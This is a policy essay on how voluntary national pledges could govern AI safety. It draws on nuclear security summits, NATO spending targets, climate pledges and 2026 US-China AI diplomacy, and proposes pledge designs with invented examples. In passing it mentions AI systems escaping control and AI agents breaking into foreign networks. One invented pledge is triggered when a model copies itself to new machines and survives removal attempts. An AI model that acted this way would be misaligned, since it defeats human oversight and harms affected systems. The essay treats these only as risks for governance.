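Security framing helps most when the danger threatens the host state itself, such as the theft of model weights or an AI system escaping control in one of the state's own data centers. Even a purely self-interested government wants to prevent both, whether or not it has made a pledge.

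### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

In 2009 Barack Obama called for the world to secure all its vulnerable nuclear material within four years, so that terrorists could not steal enough for a bomb. Leaders and officials from 47 countries met in Washington the next year. Further summits followed in Seoul and The Hague, and the series ended in Washington in 2016.

Leaders brought national promises that diplomats called "house gifts", such as giving up highly enriched uranium or ratifying a treaty. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets". No inspector checked the results, but governments reported on their progress at the next summit.

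Two American research groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, counted 67 national commitments by 30 countries at the first summit and judged about 80 percent of them complete by the second. In 2016 the White House counted more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits and said countries had carried out over three-quarters of them. Some of these promises may have required little new action, since American programs to remove uranium from foreign reactors had begun years before the first summit.

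Ukraine is a better example of possible behavior change. In 2010 it promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. The deadline evidently mattered, as did help from the United States, which supported the removal and helped build Ukraine a new research facility.

The summits worked mainly through ratcheting, because every two years leaders needed something new to announce. They also supported some learning through national training centers, one of which opened in Beijing in 2016 with American help. Voters had little influence because few of them followed what happened to research reactors. Much of the pressure came from the American president's personal interest, and that pressure weakened once the summits ended. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that scores countries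 on nuclear security, reported that progress had slowed considerably.

Rivalry between states limited the pledges from the start. They dealt mainly with civilian material, while armed forces held more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. Russia attended the first three summits but announced in late 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, that it would not attend the fourth. It complained that the organizers had too much control over the process. Around the same time, it ended most of its cooperation with the United States on protecting nuclear material inside Russia. Belarus had already suspended the removal of its enriched uranium in 2011 in response to American sanctions.

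China's record was more encouraging. In 2014, 35 countries pledged to implement international nuclear security guidelines and accept outside reviews. China and India joined later, around the time of the last summit. So a pledge among willing states can attract a rival, at least while relations are tolerable and the subject is terrorism rather than the rival's own arsenal.

Model weights are harder to account for than uranium because they can be copied. A country that ships uranium abroad has less of it left, but a government that locks up one copy of a model cannot easily prove that no other copy exists.

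### NATO's 2 percent

At a summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO members that spent less than 2 percent of their gross domestic product (GDP) on defense said they would "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. The pledge carried no formal penalty for missing the target. The figures below come from NATO, which later revised some of them.

| Year | Members at 2 percent or more | Defense spending of European members and Canada, % of GDP |
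|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 28 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 7 of 30 | 1.7 |
| 2024 (June estimate) | 23 of 32 | 2.0 |
| 2025 (estimate) | All 31 with armed forces | 2.3 |

The number of members at 2 percent rose by 4 in the first eight years and by 16 in the next two. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 can explain this sudden change, but the pledge cannot, since it was the same throughout. The approaching deadline may have helped a little. The pledge may also have contributed little to the early increase. Russia had annexed Crimea six months before the Wales summit, so Poland and the Baltic states would probably have spent more on defense anyway.

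American pressure was another cause. Donald Trump repeatedly suggested that he might not defend allies that spent too little, a more serious threat than embarrassment at a summit. The percentage can also rise because GDP falls while spending stays the same. If a country spends 1.5 percent of its GDP on defense and its economy shrinks by 6 percent, the share rises to 1.6 percent. Something like this happened in 2020, when the pandemic shrank most economies.

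The pledge probably had more influence on how much governments chose to spend than on their decision to spend more. Three days after the 2022 invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told parliament that Germany would from then on spend more than 2 percent. He needed a figure that allies and voters would recognize as serious, and NATO already had one. Defense ministers could cite the same figure in arguments with finance ministers, which is mobilization inside a government.

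Members later raised the pledge too, agreeing in June 2025 to spend 5 percent by 2035, including 3.5 percent on core defense. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, insisted that his country could meet its military obligations with about 2.1 percent.

A pledge on AI safety budgets could copy parts of NATO's spending pledge, with a simple numerical target and a yearly table of who had reached it. But NATO's pledge was an agreement among allies to become stronger against a rival. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a promise to build more data centers or chip factories, which might speed up the race.

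### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union used self-set pledges to restrain their nuclear forces in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush did not make these steps conditional on a treaty, but he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, pledged further steps the following January.

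A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet Union might have collapsed before the two sides finished negotiating. Bush's advisers drew up the plan in about three weeks. Speed may be the biggest advantage of leaving a decision to a few security officials.

The most plausible mechanism was a focal point. Each side could copy the other's categories, such as artillery shells or weapons on ships, without agreeing on numbers, which would have been very hard because outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from about 13,000 to 22,000 weapons. A brief ratchet also occurred in the second round of announcements. Public campaigns played little part.

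Both governments also had strong reasons to act without the other. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had dissolved that summer, so American nuclear artillery shells in Germany had lost most of their purpose. Bush was giving up weapons he no longer much wanted, but his announcement gave Gorbachev an occasion to match him quickly. Without it, some of those weapons might have stayed in the field for years.

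By 2004 American officials were complaining that Russia had not fully kept its promises about ground-launched weapons, but the two countries had not agreed on inspections or any other way to check. The 1991 pledges are also weak evidence about restraint between rivals at the height of their competition, because the Cold War was ending. The two countries had also just signed START, a treaty with inspections of long-range weapons, so they already had some experience of checking on each other.

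### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. After the second meeting, their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had said, though, that the two leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

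Both announcements promised another exchange by the end of November. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Testing is a sensible subject to start with because each side can use a better method without giving up a model or a chip.

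The channel may be less advanced than Bessent made it sound. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other, and its scope and operation remain unclear. Even a working channel could carry very few warnings unless the two countries also agree on what counts as an incident.

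Other channels between the two countries have failed when relations worsened. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two sides agreed to restore it but then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new military working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreements.

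Later that month, the two leaders met again at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. On 16 November, three days before their meeting, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Yet The Straits Times reported that Beijing, in its account of the meeting, called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and did not mention the chips. The two governments discussed safety during a serious dispute over technology, although how much they achieved is less clear.

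The most specific result concerned the military. Bessent said in a CNBC interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These promises differ, because a drone that selected and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first but perhaps not the second.

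Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account. It said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If both sides mean what Bessent described, the new understanding would extend this principle to other military uses. But generals do not usually want to give their authority to a machine, so the promise may require little beyond what both armed forces already intended.

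Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It does not mention AI. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

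Neither the United States nor China is offering to slow AI development. Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good", that its bad elements needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it. Bessent argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Xi has called for open-source AI, cooperation and help for developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His proposals would spread the technology more widely, but none would require China to develop it more slowly.

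### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the day before the new chip restrictions, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration came out of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States announced in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and the minerals needed to make them, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

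In the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". They define sensitive technologies broadly, to include materials, software and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage if they acquired them. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposes five, on subjects from innovation policy to supply chains. The text contains no date, sum of money or penalty.

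The Declaration therefore requires as little of any one government as the safety declarations do. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Pax Silica had grown to 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, and that critics called the effort as a whole nonbinding and unfocused. But these promises serve interests that already have support in government and industry. Officials who write export controls want allies to adopt similar ones, and chip companies want reliable supplies.

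Japan and the United Kingdom had signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety six days earlier. The United States signed the San Francisco text but not the Paris one, which suggests it will join a common effort when the stated danger is a foreign adversary. One of the five proposed groups would work on AI security and resilience, and could help members protect model weights from theft. It would be less suited to discussing whether a member's own company was training something dangerous.

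The Declaration may also make it harder for rivals to learn from each other. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes "knowledge" that could pose risks if misused or shared without permission. An official could interpret this to cover a method for testing whether a model can break into computer networks, even though such methods are among the safety tools most worth sharing. The text is also unlikely to reassure Beijing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicizing the AI supply chain.

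### Does rivalry leave room for useful pledges?

There is a serious argument that self-set pledges do not work between rivals that treat AI as a matter of national security. Hale left nuclear proliferation out of his theory because of the advantage a state can gain by free-riding, and the winner in frontier AI could gain a similar advantage. A government that believes its survival is at stake will not give up a lead in exchange for a promise it cannot check. It may not even warn its rivals of a danger. If China reported that a model had escaped from a test, it would reveal something about what the model could do, and perhaps which software flaw the model had used. American officials could then fix the flaw in their own systems and exploit it in Chinese ones.

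The historical cases support much of this argument. Russia abandoned the summits when relations broke down, NATO's pledge strengthened one side against another, and the 1991 initiatives came as the rivalry was ending. On this view, Washington and Beijing will agree only to pledges that require no sacrifice, such as keeping generals in charge of major operations, and compliance will again be high because the pledges demand little.

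Those who think narrow pledges are possible point out that accidents can cross borders. Nothing confined the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 to one country, and a flaw in widely used software can expose both Chinese and American hospitals. In the earlier example, the United States gained 3 units from exchanging test methods and China gained 5. Suppose better Chinese testing would also prevent accidents that would have done the United States 2 units of harm. The American gain would rise to 5 and the American payoff would become 5 − 5*k*. The United States would then accept the exchange at any *k* below 1, even if it resented China's gains a great deal.

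Nuclear rivals have cooperated on this basis before. In 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to an unauthorized nuclear detonation. This required little trust, because an honest warning also protected the sender from being attacked over a misunderstanding.

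Fear can lead states to accept inspections as well as warnings. Finke attributes their willingness to accept inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, to a strong belief in the danger. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. But the recognized nuclear powers largely exempted their own arsenals from those inspections, and the United States and China would presumably want to exempt their most capable models. Finke also expects states to insist on a right to withdraw, because their view of AI's dangers and benefits may change quickly.

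The case for narrow pledges is the more convincing one for accident warnings and some test methods. It does not extend to limits on development, because each side would need proof that the other had stopped. Even a warning channel needs officials who will use it when relations are bad. Confidential reporting might make them more willing, but a leader can still order them to stop answering, as happened with the hotline in 2022. A good early test would be whether either country sends a real warning during a dispute over chips.

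## Pledge designs that would strengthen the mechanisms

What a government has pledged partly determines whether its officials send a warning in the middle of a dispute. If the pledge covers only "serious" incidents, an official who would rather keep quiet can decide that an incident was not serious. She would find it much harder to avoid sending a warning if the pledge required one within 24 hours whenever an AI agent broke into a foreign computer. Studies of earlier pledges suggest that such differences in wording matter, although they test this only indirectly.

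### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what the companies had done about them (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insiders who might steal model weights. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

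The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13.3 percent. Average scores varied as much across commitments as across companies.

| Commitment | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images, audio and video | 92 |
| Public reporting on models | 64 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53 |
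| Adversarial testing | 35 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Security of model weights | 23 |

The top score is misleading because half the companies made no images, audio or video and received credit automatically. The bottom score, for model weight security, is uncertain because the study contradicts itself about Palantir. The abstract's figure of 17 percent counts Palantir as zero, while the detailed table gives it full marks. Model weight security comes last either way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

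The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main reason. For example, one commitment was to "protect children". Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The team gave credit for any constructive step when a commitment was this vague, so a company could score more easily on a vague promise than on a specific one, such as having an insider threat program.

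A score based on public disclosure cannot show how a company behaves. A company with excellent security may score zero because it publishes nothing about it, partly because the details would help thieves. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting. Another company may describe a program that barely exists. Even an accurate score cannot show whether a company would have done the same without the commitment. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they might have done anyway to advertise their products.

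The study shows that outsiders struggle to check vague promises, which is a serious problem for mobilization. It does not show that companies are more likely to keep precise promises, because it did not compare vague and precise versions of the same promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as completion, fit the company that makes them, and come with a public report, for instance after six months.

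### Vague pledges and cautious ones

Tørstad and Wiborg (2024), in *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, found that vaguer pledges under the Paris Agreement were on the whole less ambitious. This is the opposite of what one might expect if governments used vague wording to promise more than they mean to deliver. The paper distinguishes pledges that are vague because a government doesn't know how much it can achieve from those that a government blurs on purpose. In its theory, not knowing makes governments careful, because missing a target hurts them more than beating it helps.

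A simplified version of their model shows the size of this effect. Suppose a government expects to be able to test *m* AI models next year, but the true number is equally likely to be *m* − *s* or *m* + *s*. It dislikes any gap between its pledge and the result, in proportion to the square of the gap, and it minds a shortfall *w* times as much as an equal surplus. Its best pledge is then

*m* − *s*(*w* − 1)/(*w* + 1)

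If *m* is 10, *s* is 2 and *w* is 3, the government pledges 9 tests. If it is twice as unsure, so that *s* is 4, it pledges 8, even though its expected capacity is the same.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the working-paper version, Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) coded 20 features of 148 climate pledges, such as which gases a target covered, and combined them into three indexes of vagueness. They then compared each pledge's vagueness with a published estimate of its ambition. Only one index showed a statistically significant link to ambition, and that link was small and disappeared when they used different control variables. But on all three indexes, the more democratic a country was, the more strongly vagueness went with low ambition. This fits the theory, since democratic governments have more to fear from a broken promise, but a correlation cannot show that uncertainty made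 governments cautious.

Tørstad and Wiborg also asked 766 people in five democracies to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Raising an agreement's chance of success from 20 to 50 percent made people 25 percentage points more likely to choose it. Doubling the emissions cut from 20 to 40 percent added only 6 points. The sample was not representative of the five populations, but the results suggest that voters may forgive a modest promise more readily than an implausible one.

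Both kinds of vagueness are common in AI policy. A new safety institute may really not know how many models it can test, because that depends on companies. Better information could therefore lead to bolder pledges, but demanding precision without it could lead to timid ones.

### Nine designs

The table matches each of nine design features to the mechanism it would help most and the condition of AI policy it would ease. The matches are judgments, and few of the designs have a track record in AI policy.

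| Design | Mechanism it helps most | Condition it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledging acts that a government controls | Mobilization | Companies hold the expertise |
| A published baseline | Mobilization | Few organized supporters |
| Money or legislation at the time of pledging | Ratcheting | Few organized supporters |
| A common template | Focal points | Companies hold the expertise |
| Independent reviewers | Learning | Companies hold the expertise |
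| Yearly cycles with early revision | Ratcheting | Fast technical progress |
| Public reasons for any weakening | Ratcheting | Few organized supporters |
| Conditional pledges in tiers | Focal points | National security framing |
| A confidential annex | Learning | National security framing |

### What a government promises

A government cannot guarantee that frontier AI will be safe, because that depends on companies and other countries, but it can decide to fund an institute, propose a law that gives testers access to models, or require its officials to pass on warnings. Pledging such acts makes critics less dependent on companies' expertise, since a journalist who knows nothing about AI can check whether a budget contains a sum. In climate policy, promising acts is often vaguer than promising an emissions level. Thirty-five of the first Paris pledges listed only policies and actions, while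 others gave a figure for emissions. AI safety has no standard unit like the ton of carbon dioxide, so a dated act is usually the most precise promise available.

Pledging a specific act sacrifices some flexibility, since a minister may find a better approach after committing to a worse one. The design fails if a government performs the act without achieving its purpose, for example by opening an institute that has no access to companies' models. Pledges therefore need to specify the powers that make an act useful, such as access to each model for a minimum number of days.

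A baseline, published with the pledge, lists what the government already planned to do. It gives outsiders a rough estimate of *B*, the action a state would have taken without a pledge. This matters most to small groups, which seldom have the staff to search old budgets. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible method for compiling a baseline. It collects each government's laws, funding and guidance as of a fixed date, and records legal force separately from resources so that a detailed but voluntary guideline does not count as a duty. It covers seven countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union.

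Writing a baseline takes officials some time, and an accurate one may embarrass a minister who hoped to present an old program as new, which gives her a reason to falsify it. In the first round of Paris pledges, 78 measured emissions cuts against a projection of business as usual, and a government that projects high emissions can promise a large cut while changing little. An AI ministry could leave a planned program off its baseline and announce it a month later. Independent compilers would catch some of this, but they could not see classified budgets. A serious incident can also make a baseline less accurate, because a government may do far more afterward whether or not it had made a pledge. Climate policy has not solved this problem either. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist, said in Imperial College London's *COP30* that there is currently no clear way to measure how ambitious a pledge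 is, and his team has proposed judging each one partly by what the country is capable of.

Governments could also take on part of a pledge's burden when they sign. In Melnick's model, voters learn nothing from pledges because a leader who serves an industry can copy an honest leader's announcement without giving anything up. Suppose instead that signing earns any leader 3 units of goodwill but requires a testing program. The program's burden is equivalent to 2 units for an honest leader and 4 for one who serves the industry, whose backers dislike it. Only the honest leader signs. If the program is so small that the burdens are 0.5 and 1, both sign, and voters again learn nothing. The burden therefore has to be large enough to deter a leader who doesn't want the program.

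Upfront money also helps ratcheting, because an institute with staff and equipment is harder to abandon than a plan for one. *Revisiting climate ambition* makes a related argument that climate policy should prioritize current action over future intent. However, poor countries may be unable to pay before they join, so requiring a smaller sum from them would be fairer. Governments can also relabel old money as new, so this design works properly only with a baseline.

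A common template would require every state to list the act it pledges, its date, its cost, the baseline, and the official responsible. States could then compare pledges quickly, and their institutes could ask developers for the same evidence in the same format. Wang and colleagues warn against giving everyone identical duties, as the White House did when it asked companies that barely develop models to protect model weights. A short form for all states, with an extra page for those that host frontier developers, would spare a country like Sierra Leone from answering questions about weight security. The most likely failure is that governments complete the form and treat the task as done, particularly if negotiators add so many items that nobody reads it.

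### Who checks, and when

Developers should neither pay nor choose the reviewers. States could pay them through a common fund, contributing in proportion to their wealth, and a small secretariat could draw three reviewers for each country by lot. If three reviewers spent two weeks on each of nine states, the work would total 54 weeks, or about one full-time job for a year. Checking what governments had done would often take a lawyer or a budget analyst rather than someone who has built a frontier model. The reviews would still need a few technical specialists, most of whom have worked for developers. A strict ban on former employees might leave nobody qualified, so a waiting period with public disclosure of past employers seems more realistic.

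Hale recommended different reviews for different countries. Where strong ministries or campaign groups already support a pledge, reviewers can compare the country with others and judge its performance, because people at home will use the verdict. Where the state has few skilled officials and the pledge has few such supporters, he expected a problem-solving review to do more good. A panel of trusted experts would agree with each government on how to combine the two. This suits the variety of AI signatories, but a government that wants to avoid criticism would prefer the problem-solving review. Hale also suggested reviewing the countries with the most responsibility and capability more closely, which would help because states that host frontier AI developers could not then claim that they lack the capacity for a stricter review.

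A yearly cycle is about the slowest that would work for AI policy. Scholefield and colleagues describe one treaty proposal in which states would meet at least once a year to revise their compute threshold, and another suggestion of revision every couple of months. Pledges could set a yearly revision date and also name a capability whose appearance would start an early revision. Choosing the capability is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues cite another researcher, Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous outside the test. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with a result that would convince policymakers and the public, then designing the test to look for it.

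An institute may hesitate to report such a result if its government would rather not act, which is a reason to let outside reviewers see the test. Frequent revision also lowers the quality of pledges. According to a commentary listed on *The pulling power of Paris*, NUPI's page for a Norwegian research project, governments that delayed their latest climate pledges were often trying to make them more credible. Yearly AI pledges should therefore be short enough for officials to prepare properly.

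Finally, a government that wants to weaken a pledge should have to publish its reasons beforehand. This would give legislators and unions an occasion to object, even if they don't follow AI closely the rest of the year. Giving a reason is easy, however, and does not necessarily protect the pledge. Wildeford recounts that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. An explanation might matter more if a minister had to give it in person to a committee that could question her. Governments may also prefer to let a pledge lapse silently, so reviewers should count a missing renewal as a weakening. But a government that expects a humiliating hearing may promise less in the first place.

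### Pledges that depend on others, and pledges with secrets

In a tiered pledge, the first tier is unconditional and the second applies if named states do the same. Suppose the United States and China each promise to warn the other within 24 hours when an AI agent escapes onto foreign computers, and each adds that it will also explain the cause if the other does. If both governments are willing but neither wants to go first, the conditional promises let them begin together on an agreed day. Security officials can also defend a conditional promise at home because, unlike the United States in the nuclear initiatives of 1991, their country gives up nothing unless the other does too.

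Countries can also use conditions to look generous. Tørstad and Wiborg describe a country that can realistically cut emissions by 10 percent but promises "10%-20%" depending on foreign money that may never come. But poorer countries often have good reasons for conditions. Klessig traces their conditional climate pledges to a lack of resources. A useful condition states who must do what by when, and leaves the reviewers to decide whether that has happened. Even then, a conditional limit on AI development would need verification.

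The confidential annex would hold details that could help an attacker, such as how a model got through a power company's defenses. A public summary would give the number of models tested, the days of access to each, the number of serious flaws found and how many of them the developers had fixed. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about the security of model weights could weaken it, but in their table at least one company disclosed something on each of their three questions about that security. Governments, too, can probably disclose more than they do.

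Ministers would be tempted to put embarrassing facts in the classified annex along with the dangerous ones. To prevent this, states could agree in advance on what the annex may contain, and reviewers with security clearance could check that the summary matches the annex. Allies could feasibly review each other's annexes, but the United States and China would not show theirs to each other's reviewers, so rivals would have to rely on each other's summaries.

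### An illustrative pledge for a frontier host state

The following pledge and the events of its first year are invented. The country's institute starts with roughly the same budget as the American institute.

| Item | Already planned | Pledge for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's budget | $15 million | $40 million, already in the budget law |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, with no minimum time | A bill by 31 March and a law in force by 30 September giving testers 20 working days with each frontier model |
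| Warnings to other states | None | From 1 July, within 24 hours of learning that an incident has spread abroad |
| Test methods | Publish two | Publish five |
| If the other host state does the same | Nothing | Explain the cause of each incident as well as giving the warning |

The government also promises to revise the pledge within 60 days if any model in a closed test copies itself to new machines and survives a week of attempts to remove it.

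The budget increase takes effect in January, and the minister sends the access bill to the legislature on 28 March. The warning duty begins in July. In August, a model under test meets the condition for early revision. By October the government has added $10 million to the budget and amended the bill to cover models that companies use only internally. That month an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network, and officials warn the hospital's government after 19 hours. The other host state has made no matching promise, so the officials do not have to explain the cause.

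The access law misses its 30 September deadline. Developers have told a legislative committee that 20 days of access would let foreign rivals overtake them, and the committee has not yet voted. Three frontier models come out between the deadline and the end of the year, and the institute gets its 20 days of access to only one. After the deadline, an opposition legislator asks about the law, and the minister has to explain the delay in public.

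In November the reviewers report that the government kept the part of its pledge that it controlled, proposing the bill, but missed the part that depended on the legislature. They recommend pledging something the government can do alone. Prabhakar and colleagues note that procurement rules can make safety expectations a condition of selling to the state. The next pledge therefore bars ministries from buying any frontier model that the institute has not had for 20 days. This is weaker than a law, because a developer could refuse to provide its model and forgo the sales, but it does not need the committee's consent.

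Compared with the baseline, the institute has $35 million more, three more test methods are public, and another country has received a warning. Some of this might have happened anyway, particularly after the August test. The pledge's clearest contribution is the public argument over the missed law. Without the pledge, the law would have stalled with few people noticing.

### An illustrative pledge for a state with no frontier developer

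This second invented pledge comes from a middle-income country that buys its AI systems abroad and has a small cybersecurity agency.

| Item | Already planned | Pledge for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two AI specialists | Six, with $1 million already in the budget |
| Incident reports | Breaches of personal data only | From 1 July, hospitals, banks and ministries report serious AI incidents within 72 hours |
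| Protection for testers | None | A bill by 31 May that protects good-faith testing of released models from lawsuits |
| Public tests | None | Test three models in the country's main languages and publish the results |
| If donors provide $500,000 of computing by 1 April | Nothing | Test eight models instead of three |

This country can test in local languages better than most developers, whose safeguards may work less well in languages they have tested less.

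The agency hires four specialists by March and copies its reporting form from another government's website, which saves it several months. Parliament receives the bill on time. Donors provide only $200,000 of computing by April, so the promise to test eight models does not apply. Nobody can dispute that, because the pledge stated how much computing the promise depended on and by what date.

Between July and December the agency receives 23 incident reports, 19 from banks and four from ministries. Hospitals send none, which is the most useful result of the year because they use AI too and are probably not reporting their problems. The agency would have missed this if it had counted only the total.

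The agency publishes one public test instead of the three it pledged, because two of its six specialists leave in August for better-paid jobs at a bank. The responsible minister explains this in November. Criticism would not bring the specialists back, so the reviewers treat the miss as a practical problem and put the agency in touch with a neighboring country that shares one of its languages. The two governments promise to carry out two tests together in 2028. Because this is fewer than the earlier pledge, the minister publishes her reasons.

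The country pledged three tests (*P*) and ran one (*A*), against a baseline of zero (*B*), so it changed its behavior even though it broke its pledge. The reporting rule may matter more than the tests, because other governments can adopt the form and learn from the hospitals' lack of response.

### Scoring the Paris Declaration

The same list can be applied to a real case, the Paris Declaration of November 2026. Each design scores 1 point if the text contains it, half a point if the text contains a weaker version, and 0 if it is absent. The quotations come from the version published by the Government of the Netherlands.

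| Design | What the text contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acts a government controls | Whistleblower channels, with no date | ½ |
| Published baseline | Nothing | 0 |
| Money or legislation at signing | Nothing | 0 |
| Common template | A standard format for findings about models, but none for what states do | ½ |
| Independent reviewers | "Independent third-party evaluation" of compliance with safety standards, with no rule on who pays or chooses, and no review of states | ½ |
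| Yearly cycle with early revision | Nothing | 0 |
| Public reasons for weakening | Nothing | 0 |
| Conditional tiers | Nothing | 0 |
| Confidential annex | Publication of "non-sensitive findings", with no arrangement for the rest | ½ |

The total is 2 out of 9. Another scorer could reasonably give 1 or 3, as the disagreements over the White House commitments suggest. The designs also differ in importance. The score covers the document, not the signatories' conduct. Britain, for example, increased its institute's budget a few weeks before signing, although the text did not require it.

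CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Yet none of the five designs that score zero is a penalty. The French presidency gave the text a more modest title than the Dutch government did (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

Governments can still add some of what is missing. The text remains open to new supporters, according to Libnanews. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to give AI a prominent place when Britain chairs the Group of 20 (G20) in 2027. If each of the nine states brought a one-page report to a meeting that year, listing what it had done, what it had already planned and what it would do next, they would have the start of a review. The whistleblower channels would be a good first item, because a state can set them up without access to models or agreement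 with a rival.

### Would stricter designs drive states away?

Hale thought the Paris Agreement needed wide flexibility because important countries might otherwise abandon it, as some had abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. Baselines, deadlines and independent reviewers reduce flexibility. The United States and China, whose participation matters most, would have the most to lose from outside scrutiny, so they might stay out, or join and promise almost nothing.

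Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a loose agreement would change the behavior of the states it attracts. Suppose, for illustration, that action by one frontier host state does as much good as equal action by 20 other states. A strict agreement attracts nine ordinary states, each of which changes its behavior by 1 unit, for a total of 9. A loose agreement attracts the same nine and the host state, but the nine change by only 0.2 units each, for a total of 1.8. The loose agreement does more good only if the host state makes up more than the difference of 7.2. To do that, it must change by more than 0.36 units (7.2 ÷ 20), nearly twice as much as each of the other signatories.

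The record so far gives little reason to expect that stricter pledges would drive many governments away. Both host states signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where they didn't have to commit to anything specific, but neither signed the Paris Declaration, which asked little more of governments. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that after the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within about a week. Germany had not signed the Paris Declaration, though it was no more demanding than the San Francisco one. Governments seem to choose these agreements more for their purpose than for their leniency. These are only a few cases, though, and no AI agreement has yet been strict enough to show how many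 states would refuse to sign because of its strictness.

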